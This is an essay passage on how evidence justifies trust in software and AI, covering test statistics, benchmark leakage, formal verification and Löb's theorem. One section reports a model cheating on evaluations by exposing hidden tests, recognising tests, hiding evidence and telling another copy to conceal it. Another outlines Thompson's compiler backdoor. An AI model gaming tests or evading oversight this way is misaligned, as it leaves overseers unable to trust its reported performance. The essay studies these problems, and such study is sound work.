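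Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their basic message after twenty years, but they accepted that computers now let engineers simulate far more operation than before. The doubt is then whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the "oracle", whatever decides which outputs are correct, is accurate. Engineers could test fracture-detection software on a million X-rays, but if 1% of the reference answers are wrong, even a perfect program will appear to fail on 1% of the images, and testing it on more X-rays will not remove that error.

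### From a passed test to a careful designer

In the four-step argument, the nurse practitioner concluded that the designers were competent because their systems perform well. Performance can support this conclusion, and an invented example shows how much. Suppose a designer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful designers build a sound system 90% of the time, and careless ones do so 30% of the time. A sound system passes the hospital's test 99% of the time, and an unsound one 40% of the time.

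Before the test, the probability that the system is sound is 60%, halfway between 90% and 30%. When it passes, this rises to 79%:

(0.6 × 0.99) / (0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 0.79

The pass also reflects well on the designers. Systems by careful designers pass 93.1% of the time (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.4), and systems by careless designers pass 57.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.4). The probability that these designers are careful therefore rises from 50% to 62%:

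0.931 / (0.931 + 0.577) ≈ 0.62

If the same designers now build a new system, the hospital can put the probability that it is sound at 67% (0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.3) instead of 60%, and the reasoning so far is valid.

Applying this improved view of the designers to the system that has already passed is a mistake because it counts the same result twice. Someone might reason that designers this good have a 67% chance of building a sound system, and that this system's pass raises the probability to 83%, but the 67% already depends on that pass. Repeating this update gives 87%, and further repetitions move the figure towards 96%, although the hospital has still run only one test.

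The correct probability that each system is sound would be 83% if the designers had built a second system and it had also passed its own test. This assumes that the two systems have nothing in common except their designers.

A separate audit can also add evidence. Suppose that auditors examine how the designers work, without looking at the test result, and conclude that the designers are 80% likely to be careful. The system then has a 78% chance of being sound before the test and a 90% chance after passing it. Combining the audit and the test is legitimate because they are different pieces of evidence. It would not be legitimate if the pass had influenced the auditors' findings.

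| What the hospital takes into account | Designers are careful | This system is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 60% |
| The pass | 62% | 79% |
| The same pass counted twice (a mistake) | 72% | 83% |
| A separate audit, before the test | 80% | 78% |
| The audit and the pass | 87% | 90% |

How much an audit can add depends on the test, and design evidence is most valuable where tests are weak. Here, unsound systems often pass, so the designers still matter a great deal after a system passes. A system that passes has a 96% chance of being sound if its designers are careful, but only 51% if they are careless. If only 1% of unsound systems passed, these figures would be 99.9% and 98%, and the hospital would hardly need to know who built the system.

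### Failures that go unreported

The calculation assumes that the hospital would have heard about a failure. Suppose instead that the company built three systems, tested each once, and shows the hospital one that passed. Careless designers would get at least one pass about 92% of the time, and careful designers almost always would. Seeing a pass therefore raises the probability that the designers are careful from 50% to only 52%. Confidence in the system itself falls less, from 79% to 74%, because it did pass its own test.

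A reported pass is even weaker evidence of soundness if the company tested one system three times on different sets of X-rays and reported only the best result. If the results are independent, an unsound system will pass at least one of the three tests about 78% of the time. The probability that the system is sound, given a reported pass, is then about 66%. To interpret a score, a hospital needs to know how many systems the company built and how many times it tested them.

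Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that such records were missing. Nobody was collecting evidence on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false, for example, and they said that the market encouraged secrecy. As a result, people could not learn from decades of experience which methods worked. Duede makes a similar point about the lost records of failed networks, but here the missing failures may belong to the company whose record the hospital is using.

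Selection can mislead even if every company is honest. Suppose that 50 companies each enter a program that misreads 10% of X-rays in a contest with 30 images. Each program has a 4% chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one gets it is almost 90%. That winner will have a perfect record despite a true error rate of 10%. Its designers may be no better than the other 49 teams, and a new set of images would probably show this.

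### Equal scores and different behaviour

Even a large, honestly reported test can fail to distinguish a sound network from an unsound one. Duede relied on this point when he questioned test scores. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training method underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on cases kept out of the training data.

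They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which a network scores better on the data by learning the wrong rule. Winkler and colleagues (2019) described a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks carried information about the surgeons' judgment, a network that ignored them would have scored worse. Better designers could have foreseen the problem and removed the marked images. In an underspecified case, a network with the right rule would score as well as one with the wrong rule, and training may produce either.

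D'Amour and colleagues tested for this by training networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees examples. The networks scored about equally on ordinary tests, but some did much better than others on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal what a network relies on. The researchers found evidence of underspecification in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records.

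This limits what a user can infer from the designers. Two fracture networks could come from the same team, training data and code, yet behave differently on an unfamiliar scanner because of a random number. An audit of the team's care would not reveal which network was better unless it included an inspection of the networks or their outputs. Similarly, a company that retrains its software can't assume that the new version is as reliable as the old one, even if their scores are identical. In the earlier calculation, if unsound networks pass the test as often as sound ones, a pass leaves the probability of soundness at 60%.

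Stress tests can restore some of the test's value. A stratified test compares results for different groups, such as children and adults. A shifted test changes the conditions, such as by using images from another manufacturer's scanner. A contrastive test alters one image in a way that should have a known effect on the output, as in the earlier example of a mirrored wrist. Each can expose a bad rule that an ordinary test would miss, but somebody has to think of the relevant change first. Careful designers can help here because they are more likely to know what changes their users will encounter.

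### Judging a source by how plausible it sounds

Most users notice whether what a source says sounds right, but don't run tests. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) uses simulations of otherwise optimal reasoners to show that misjudging the quality of one's evidence can make one's beliefs less accurate, and compares ways of estimating that quality. One is outcome-based updating, in which a person compares a source's reports with what turns out to be true. Another is expectation-based updating, in which she compares them with what she already believes.

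Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, illustrate the second method with Anna, who sees an acquaintance claim on social media that vaccination causes autism. Anna thinks this is false, so she lowers her opinion of the acquaintance. But if she previously thought him reliable, she should also become slightly less sure that the claim is false. In a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. If h is the prior probability of the claim, r is the prior probability that the source is reliable, and a random source makes the claim half the time, the new probability that the source is reliable is:

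hr / (hr + (1 − r)/2)

Suppose the nurse practitioner thinks there is a 50% chance that the fracture software is reliable. She looks at a wrist, puts the chance of a break at 10%, and then sees that the software has marked one. Her trust in the software should fall to 17%, while her probability of a break should rise to 25%. If she had put the chance of a break at 90%, the same mark would have raised her trust to 64%. Her trust changes in both cases even though no one has found out whether the wrist is broken.

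This way of learning has some merit. A source that often contradicts well-founded opinions is probably unreliable, and the nurse practitioner formed her opinion without the software. But the evidence is only as good as her opinion. She will lose trust in software that is better than she is when it marks breaks she overlooked, and gain trust in software that makes the same mistakes she does.

The method also makes double counting easy. Suppose the nurse practitioner initially gives a 50% chance that the wrist is broken and a 50% chance that the software is reliable. The software marks a break, and she correctly raises the probability of a break to 75% and leaves her trust in the software at 50%. She then runs the same image again. A network with fixed weights will give the same answer, so she learns nothing. But if she treats the answer as a new report and applies the model to her revised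 opinions, she will reach 90% for the break and 60% for the software. After a third run, the figures are 97% and 73%. Her trust in the software has risen because its answers match a belief she got from it, as happened with Roxanne's fuel gauge.

Researchers can avoid this error by representing all the reports from one source together, as applications of the Bovens–Hartmann model consistently do, according to Merdes and colleagues. A rival model by Erik Olsson treats all reports as independent, even those from the same source. It also allows for sources that are usually wrong, so a person who has come to distrust a source may take a true report from it as evidence that the claim is false. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, refer to "disastrous recent results" for this model before presenting new simulations of it. Merdes and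 colleagues conclude that neither model solves the bootstrapping problem for testimony. To escape it, a person must be able to check at least some outcomes.

### Faulty answer keys and leaked answers

Checking outcomes requires a correct answer key that the system hasn't already seen. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, turned out to have flaws in both respects. Its 500 problems come from public software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and must change the code to fix it, and hidden tests then check whether the change works. OpenAI published this set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three engineers checking each one independently.

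In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems (about 82). Some hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one case, the tests required a function named get_annotation, which wasn't mentioned in the problem description. Others checked for features that weren't in the description.

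Because the auditors chose problems that o3 often failed, the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the set would be faulty. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so a large share of the unsolved problems may have been impossible to solve fairly.

These faults make good models look worse, but OpenAI also found a problem that makes models look better than they are. The original human solutions are public, and every leading model it examined could reproduce from memory at least some of them or specific details of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not mention. The model's written reasoning contained memorized information about roughly when the software's developers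 had introduced that parameter.

Here, the AI had been exposed to the reference answers, which makes agreement likely for reasons other than competence. The fracture study by Bousson and colleagues had a similar problem, because the AI's answers had entered the reference standard. The designer calculation shows that faulty problems and leaked answers together can make a pass count against soundness. Suppose that faulty problems reduce the pass rate of sound systems from 99% to 80%, while leaked answers raise the pass rate of unsound systems from 40% to 90%. A pass would then lower the probability of soundness from 60% to 57%. OpenAI itself reasoned similarly when it treated success on nearly impossible problems as a sign that a model had been exposed to the answers.

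OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less leakage. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI has since audited that set too, checking the models' attempts and records of how they failed for problems with the evaluation. A rapid rise in scores may reflect real progress, faults in the test, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

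### Models that exploit or recognise a test

A system may also pass by exploiting the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in preliminary submissions to reveal the contents of hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

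The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. Each way of scoring the cheating attempts can be defended. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other scores supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend to judge that the model was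 not far beyond its competitors. This was reasonable, but it means METR's conclusion rested largely on evidence from outside its own test.

METR also observed that the model often showed awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This matters most for tests of whether a system behaves well, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. Suppose that a model breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary tasks but in only 1% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of them, testers will see it break the rule 1.9% of the time:

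0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

They will underestimate its failure rate in use by a factor of five. More tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed some overt bad behaviour, including cheating and concealing what it had done. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared this behaviour, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been noticed too. If future models show far less bad behaviour, METR may become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

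Fewer observed failures could mean that a model is better or that it is more evasive, so METR's concern does not make a clean record bad news in general. Which explanation is more likely depends on how the developers trained the model and what they can see of its workings. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle the question, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

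### From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

Most outputs of a successful system go unchecked, so users have to judge them by the system's record on checked outputs. Whether this is safe depends on why the other outputs went unchecked.

The easiest case is when checking is possible but expensive. Suppose a hospital can afford CT scans for 300 of its next 10,000 wrist patients. If it chooses them at random, it can treat the software's results on these 300 as a fair sample of its results on the rest. If doctors choose whom to scan, they will probably pick the puzzling wrists, and the software may look worse than it is. If they scan only the wrists the software has marked, they will never discover the breaks it missed. The hospital should also choose the patients after the software has read their X-rays, so that nothing in the images can reveal which cases are tests.

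In other cases, such as a climate model's projection for 2100, nobody can check the answer yet. People can compare the model with past temperatures, which helps if the same physical processes will govern the future climate, but helps less if new ones become important. Littlewood and Strigini described a similar limit for ordinary software in 1993. Engineers could often predict a program's reliability from tests that resembled its use, but they could not test it in one environment and calculate its reliability in another, because they had no measure of how demanding an environment was.

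The hardest case is a system that may be better than the people who check it. Suppose developers trained fracture software on radiologists' labels. It may have learned to detect fractures, or to detect what radiologists call fractures. These two rules give the same output on every X-ray that radiologists read correctly, so a long record of success on such images has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. The rules differ only on the breaks that radiologists miss, where a panel of radiologists cannot tell which rule the software is following.

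A better instrument can extend the test a little further. The hospital could collect X-rays on which a panel saw no break but a CT scan found one, and mix them with X-rays of wrists that CT showed to be intact. If the software reports breaks in many of the first set and few of the second, it has learned something that the panel could not have checked. Researchers can use the same method elsewhere by giving a system problems that one group of judges cannot assess but to which a better-informed group has the answers. Success would be evidence that the system can be accurate beyond the first group's ability.

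It would not show what happens where the better-informed group's ability stops. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with an attempt to make software very reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours. Testers who ran the system for a year would probably see no joint failures. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

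Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate will tend to write programs that fail on the same ones. Butler and Finelli add that such experiments can only refute the assumption. The experiments use programs that fail often enough to observe, so a favourable result would not show that far more reliable programs also fail independently.

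Tests of whether accuracy carries over to harder problems can also expose a system that gets worse as its answers become harder to check, but a system that passes them all could still fail on slightly harder problems. To trust it on those problems, a user needs a reason to think that nothing relevant changes, and this reason must come from knowledge of the subject or of how the system works. For the network that adds numbers modulo 113, people know that combining rotations gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. For fracture software, physics explains why a hairline break might leave a trace on an X-ray that no radiologist notices, but not whether the network responds to that trace.

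## Formal proof that a system meets its specification

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose the fracture software gives every X-ray in a queue an urgency score, and a short hand-written routine finds the highest score so that a radiologist sees that patient first. The routine remembers the first score and goes through the rest in order. Whenever it meets a higher score, it remembers that one instead. Its specification is that the score it ends with is at least as high as every score in the queue. The proof has three steps:

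1. After reading the first score, the routine remembers a score at least as high as every score it has read.
2. If this is true at some point, it stays true after the next score. If the next score is higher, the routine switches to it, and it is higher than all the earlier ones too. Otherwise, the remembered score is at least as high as the new one.
3. So it is still true after the last score, when the routine has read the whole queue.

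The proof holds for a queue of any length, which no amount of testing could establish. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) credits Alan Turing and John von Neumann with each using this method of proof on a small program, long before Robert Floyd described it in general form in 1967.

In a machine-checked proof, someone writes every step in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows by fixed rules of logic. The proof is design evidence because nobody has to look at the routine's answers. It also passes both parts of the independence test, because a routine that broke the specification would have no valid proof, and the checker does not rely on the routine working.

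### The specification and the machine

The specification may not capture what the hospital wants. A routine that found the highest score and added one would also meet it. The hospital could exclude that routine by requiring the result to be one of the scores in the queue. But if the staff use 1 for the most urgent cases and 10 for the least, a routine that finds the highest score will still pick the wrong patient. In the extreme case, a specification rules out nothing. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that any program provably meets a specification that is trivially true.

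The proof also relies on a simplified picture of the computer. It assumes that of any two scores, either one is higher or they are equal. But computers store some invalid results, such as zero divided by zero, as a value called NaN ("not a number"), and a test of whether a score is higher than NaN is always false. If the first score in the queue is NaN, the routine will never replace it. A more careful proof could allow for NaN, but it would still assume that the processor works and that the compiler correctly translates the source code into machine instructions.

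Engineers have nevertheless proved useful things about large programs. One such program is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) reports asking a colleague, Gerwin Klein, what his team still tests in seL4. They test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it does not cover, and timing. They also test verified code to check that the specification matches what they intended. Paulson mentions a study of C compilers that found bugs in CompCert, a largely verified compiler, but only in its unverified parts. He concludes that people are not finding bugs in verified code. Paulson created the proof assistant Isabelle, so he is hardly neutral, but the CompCert result is impressive because the same testers examined both verified and unverified code.

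### Would anyone believe a proof that nobody reads?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought such successes unlikely. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that program verification was "bound to fail". Mathematicians, they said, come to believe a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and mistakes gradually surface. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo and colleagues thought program verifications would not get this scrutiny, because nobody would want to read them. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code, gets back 20,000 lines of proof and can only believe them blindly.

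The main reply to the objection that nobody reads formal proofs is that a computer can read them. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) quotes W. D. Maurer's 1979 comparison that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. The paper also describes a case in which human review was not enough. Thomas Hales used extensive computer calculation to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After three years, the reviewers believed the proof was correct but could not check it thoroughly, so Hales began a project to have proof assistants check it.

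De Millo and colleagues were roughly right about the length of verifications, since the proof of seL4 ran to about 200,000 lines for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. But they were wrong to infer that such a proof would be worthless. They had also complained that nobody had verified a working system, which is no longer true. Even so, at a 2021 event described in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper*, De Millo and Lipton agreed that their points had stood the test of time.

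Users' wishes are informal and a program is formal, so at some stage a person must translate one into the other, and no proof can show that the translation is right. Maurer accepted this, saying that a proof of correctness needs both a formal and an informal step. Joshua Turner, in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979), added that a specification written for a computer is itself a kind of program and can contain the same sorts of mistakes. In his view, verification shows only that two encodings of the same idea agree.

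Agreement between two encodings is still valuable if people produced them separately. De Millo and colleagues observed that they often don't, because when a program fails, its developers may change the specification to fit it. If the developers would keep adjusting the specification until a proof succeeded, they would get a proof whether or not the program did what its users needed. The proof would be valid, but it would be poor evidence that the specification was right. Someone who had no part in the adjustments should compare the specification with the intended use.

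A proof can also encourage people to leave out safeguards. De Millo and colleagues quote the notes on Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers made no special provision for handling errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified. A designer who trusted the proof about urgency scores might likewise leave out a check for NaN.

In *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport grants that De Millo and colleagues made excellent observations, but accuses them of contrasting a reasonable engineering approach that ignores verification with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held. In his original letter, he compared testing a program to testing a theorem on a few diagrams, which was all geometers could do before Euclid.

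### Can anyone prove a fact about a physical computer?

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a more fundamental objection in *Program verification*. He argued that people can establish an algorithm's properties by deduction because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a running program is part of a chain of physical causes, so people can learn how it behaves only from experience. He concluded that verification could not guarantee a program's performance even in theory.

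Ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification*, published in Communications of the ACM. They said that nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had done so when he wrote that people could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. When Barwise quoted Hoare's sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote to say that Barwise had dropped the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the phrase settled little, because "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

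Fetzer also distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is inconclusive. Once both sides accept this distinction, they disagree mainly about how valuable relative verification is. Barwise thought it was very valuable, and compared it to any other use of mathematics, where a theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits. Computers are a favourable case because people built them and know well how they work. Ladkin thinks his trivially true specification refutes Fetzer outright. It refutes the claim that nobody can verify any program, but it doesn't refute Fetzer's point about performance, because we can't use such a specification to predict anything about the machine.

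Barwise was less optimistic about modelling what surrounds the computer. A proof that an entire system does its job also needs a model of its setting and its users, including what they believe about the system. He said that modelling the solar system was "a piece of cake" by comparison. For the urgency routine, the model would have to include the staff who might think that 1 means most urgent.

People trust the hardware because of experience, including the correct outputs of other programs on the same kind of processor. A proof about a program running on a real machine therefore rests partly on evidence from other programs' outputs. The argument is not circular, because it does not rely on the outputs it is meant to justify.

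### Who checks the checker?

Harvey Abramson, another of the 1979 correspondents, imagined running a program verifier on itself. He asked whether anyone would believe the result if the output was "Verified", and why. A faulty verifier that accepted everything would produce the same output, so this is self-verification in the sense discussed earlier. Using a second verifier to check the first starts the familiar regress of checks.

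Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a similar problem affects anyone who inspects source code. A compiler is usually written in the language it compiles, so people use an old version of the compiler to build a new one. Thompson described an attack that takes advantage of this:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
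2. He adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes.
3. He builds this compiler and then deletes both changes from its source code.

The source code of the password program and the compiler is now clean, but every compiler built with the corrupted one will be corrupted too. An inspector would find the same source code whether or not the attack had happened, so the inspection gives no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). A formal proof about the source code would not help either. Engineers can avoid this problem by proving properties of the machine code itself, as Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein did for much of seL4 in 2013.

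David A. Wheeler's remedy, published in 2005 and extended in his 2009 doctoral dissertation, uses a second compiler. Suppose someone suspects compiler A and has its source code, which A's makers say they compiled with A itself. She first compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, B. The resulting program's machine code will differ from A's, because B translates differently, but it should behave as A's source specifies. She then uses this program to compile A's source again. If A is clean, the result should match A bit for bit, because two programs that behave the same way have compiled the same source. If A contains Thompson's attack, the result will differ unless B inserted the same attack.

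B can have bugs, but the check requires that nobody has planted the same attack in both compilers. Whether anyone has is a factual question about where B came from. An old compiler by a different team is a good choice because its developers are unlikely to have planned for A. Wheeler's method therefore provides an independent check that A matches its source code, but someone must still read that source to see whether it openly contains an attack.

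Proof checkers present a simpler problem. The programs that help people find proofs are large and complicated, but in the 1970s Robin Milner and his colleagues designed a system in which only a small core, now called the kernel, can declare something a theorem. The kernel does so only by applying the basic rules of logic. A bug elsewhere may prevent someone from finding a proof, but it can't make the kernel accept a false one. The kernel of HOL Light, one such system, is only a few hundred lines long.

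A small kernel reduces the amount of code that people must trust, so that they can read all of it carefully, but it does not by itself provide an independent check. That requires somebody else to write another checker for the same rules and run it on the same proof, as several programmers have done for the proof assistant Lean. A false theorem would then have to pass both checkers. Separate programmers can still make similar mistakes, as in the experiment with 27 versions of a program. Both checkers also apply the same rules, so they will share any flaw in those rules.

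### Löb's theorem

One might hope that a system of rules could prove its own soundness. A result that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out for any consistent theory strong enough to reason about arithmetic and its own proofs. Call the theory T, and write □P for "T can prove P". If T could establish its own soundness, it would prove □P → P, meaning "if T can prove P, then P is true", for every statement P. Löb's theorem is that T proves □P → P only when it already proves P. The proof starts by supposing that T proves □P → P for some P:

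1. Using a technique of Kurt Gödel's, construct a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to □L → P, or "if T can prove L, then P".
2. Suppose T can prove L. Then it can also prove □L → P. It can prove □L too, because it can check its own proof of L. So it can prove P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it also proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
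5. T can check that proof, so it proves □L. With step 3, this gives P.

Let P be a falsehood such as 0 = 1. If T is consistent, it cannot prove P, so it cannot prove "if T can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. That sentence amounts to a statement that T is consistent, which gives Gödel's earlier result that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency.

The theorem is no reason to distrust T. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be little comfort anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that it is consistent. A stronger theory can often prove that T is sound, but then people have to trust the stronger theory. In 2006 John Harrison used HOL Light to check a proof that HOL Light's own rules are consistent, and he needed an assumption that those rules do not include. His work could still expose mistakes in how the rules had been written down, even though it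 could not justify them without further assumptions.

### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem becomes a practical obstacle when an AI system must decide whether to build another one or change its own code. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that, in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as it did. The principle applies to what an agent can predict in the time available, since a patient person could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand. So an agent that approves a more capable successor must do so without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

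In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed where the difficulty arises. They call agents "tiling" if they approve successors much like themselves, which approve similar successors in turn. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot list the successor's actions, so it must prove in general that all of them will be safe. It knows that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action is safe, it must also prove, for every possible action, that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. The agent therefore cannot approve a successor with exactly its own standards.

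The system can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory, because a stronger theory can prove a weaker one sound. But that successor will need a still weaker one, and the theories may eventually become too weak to be useful. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, though they said that these only partly addressed the underlying problem. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues took another approach with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring proofs. Roughly speaking, the algorithm comes to trust its own later probabilities, but this result concerns its behavior in the limit, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

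The obstacle applies only to approval in advance. If the successor has to submit a proof before each action, the first agent can check each proof individually and needs no general principle about T. This is safer, but the successor can act only when it can produce a proof, and only as fast as the first agent can check it.

### What people can prove about neural networks

A trained network is a precise mathematical function, so people can prove things about it. A toy network shows how. It reads the brightness of two pixels, a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1, and marks a fracture if this score is above zero:

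score = max(0, a + b − 0.5) − max(0, a − b)

Suppose both pixels are at 0.5 and someone wants to know whether changing each by up to 0.1 could remove the mark. Both pixels are then between 0.4 and 0.6. The first term is at least 0.3 and the second is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.1. The mark therefore stays for all of the infinitely many images in this range.

If the pixels may change by up to 0.2, the same method fails. The first term could be as low as 0.1 and the second as high as 0.4, so the method shows only that the score is at least −0.3. But these extremes cannot occur together, which a verifier can show by considering two cases. If a is at least b, the score is 2b − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If a is less than b, the second term is zero and the score is again at least 0.1. So the mark stays, but the proof needed two cases. A network with 300 such terms could need up to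 2³⁰⁰ cases, and the hard part is avoiding most of them.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks of about this size, built for ACAS Xu, a system that prevents drones from colliding with other aircraft. One property was that a network would not report "clear of conflict" if another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. This specification is useful because people can state it in terms of distance, angle and speed, which are the network's inputs.

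Methods have improved since then, partly thanks to an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds and case splits much as in the toy example, won it every year from 2021 to 2024. The 2022 problems included some on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though these allowed only tightly limited changes to an image. Large language models can have thousands of times as many weights.

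For image classifiers, the property usually proved is that small changes to a given image won't alter the output. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the output is right. If fracture-detection software misses a break, such a proof would show that it also misses the break in every slightly altered copy of the image. Because fracture detection has no exact specification, nobody can prove that the software does it correctly.

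The gap between model and machine reappears here. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round their results. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this difference to find images on which a network broke a property that a verifier had reported as proved. Verifiers also contain bugs. Xingjian Zhou and colleagues found some in 2024 by testing verifiers on networks in which they had hidden violations. Some tools now produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check, for the same reason that proof assistants have kernels.

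### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a mathematical model of the world it acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

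Suppose an AI system controls a patient's insulin pump. The world model would describe how her blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might be that the chance of a dangerous drop in blood sugar on any day is below one in 10,000. The verifier would then have to show that the system's doses meet this specification for every course of events the model allows. One attraction is that nobody needs to understand the network that chooses the doses, since a simple program could block any dose that lacks a proof.

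Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that such a proof is only about the model. People do not have complete and accurate models of bodies or societies, or the detailed measurements needed to use them. If the patient catches an infection that the model leaves out, the guarantee no longer applies to her. This is Barwise's worry about the environment, and it is more serious here because proponents hope to protect against powerful systems that may do things their designers never considered.

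Supporters can reply that a model need not be complete if it is cautious. It could allow for a wide range of responses to insulin, including those of people with infections, and the verifier would approve only doses that are safe for all of them. But a wider range means the verifier will approve fewer doses, until the pump may be of little use. The proposal therefore looks most promising for narrow tasks with well-understood physics, such as ACAS Xu's, and much less promising for a general assistant whose specification would have to cover harm to anyone.

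The world model could also reintroduce circularity, because writing a detailed one is so much work that people may ask an AI system to do it. If clinicians accept the model because a capable system wrote it, the proof rests on an unchecked output. They can avoid this by comparing the model with measurements from patients, which gives them independent evidence of its accuracy.

### Proving one answer instead of the whole system

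A proof of a single answer requires much less. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers, without relying on the program's design, its track record or the honesty of its makers.

AI systems can now write machine-checkable proofs for research mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many with proofs in Lean. A mathematician who doubts a result that has a Lean proof can check it with Lean's kernel, and perhaps a second checker, without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. By contrast, proving in advance that the model would write only valid proofs is far beyond current methods.

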